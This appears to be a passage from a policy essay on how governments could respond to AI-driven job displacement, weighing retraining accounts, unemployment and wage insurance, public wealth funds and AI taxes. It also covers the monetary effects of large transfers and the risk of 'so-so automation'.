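The case for leaving most of the adjustment to the market rests partly on how uncertain AI's effects still are. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI jobs panic is still waiting on the evidence* notes that there was no sign of widespread job losses and that economists' estimates of AI's effects range from modest to enormous. Sweeping rules written now could be wrong and hard to undo. Public retraining programs have mostly had disappointing results, and officials have no special ability to predict which occupations will survive.

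Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute thinks workers must take responsibility for their own retraining, with better information and some financial help. He suggests lifelong learning accounts modeled on retirement savings plans (Fed Communities' *Millions ready to work but face barriers, new and old*). Workers could then choose their own courses and change direction as AI improved. But an account doesn't provide the contacts with employers that seem to make sectoral programs work, and low-paid workers would struggle to save much.

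The uncertainty is a better argument against restricting AI than against helping workers. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance cost little if few people lose their jobs, because few people claim them. Training programs take years to build, so a government that waited for clear evidence of mass displacement would start too late. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) also argues for acting now. Lipson argues that if the shock proves small, countries will still have made useful reforms at modest cost.

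None of these tools would be enough if AI could do most work more cheaply than people. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) distinguish a future in which workers have to replace old expertise with new from one in which human expertise loses its economic value. Training helps only in the first. Proposals for the second include public wealth funds, which would own shares in companies and pay the public a dividend, and broader stock ownership. Anthropic (2026) argued in its *Economic Policy Framework* that if AI becomes a general substitute for labor, the main task will be sharing the gains widely. As an AI company, it has a large financial interest in how governments do this.

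If AI put 10 percent of the labor force, about 17 million people, out of work, paying each of them the same $500 a week would cost about $440 billion a year. A wealth fund that earned 4 percent a year after inflation would need around $11 trillion to cover that. Taxes on AI or its owners could raise money sooner, but a tax on tokens would discourage uses that help workers, such as a nurse writing up her notes with AI, as well as uses that replace them.

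Transfers on this scale would also affect the Fed. In a slump like the one in Fornaro and Wolf's model, they would support spending and help prevent further layoffs. In the fully employed boom that Cook described, borrowing to fund the same payments could add to inflation, much as a rate cut would. Taxing people who would otherwise have spent the money would reduce that effect more than taxing savings would.

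Large transfers would be easiest to afford if AI made the country much richer. Katz thinks the worst outcome is what economists call "so-so automation", in which AI is just good enough to replace people but adds little to productivity. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* at Jackson Hole, he said that highly productive AI would create many new jobs and industries, while mediocre AI could displace a lot of workers without doing so. With mediocre AI, governments would have many more people to support and little extra income to tax.
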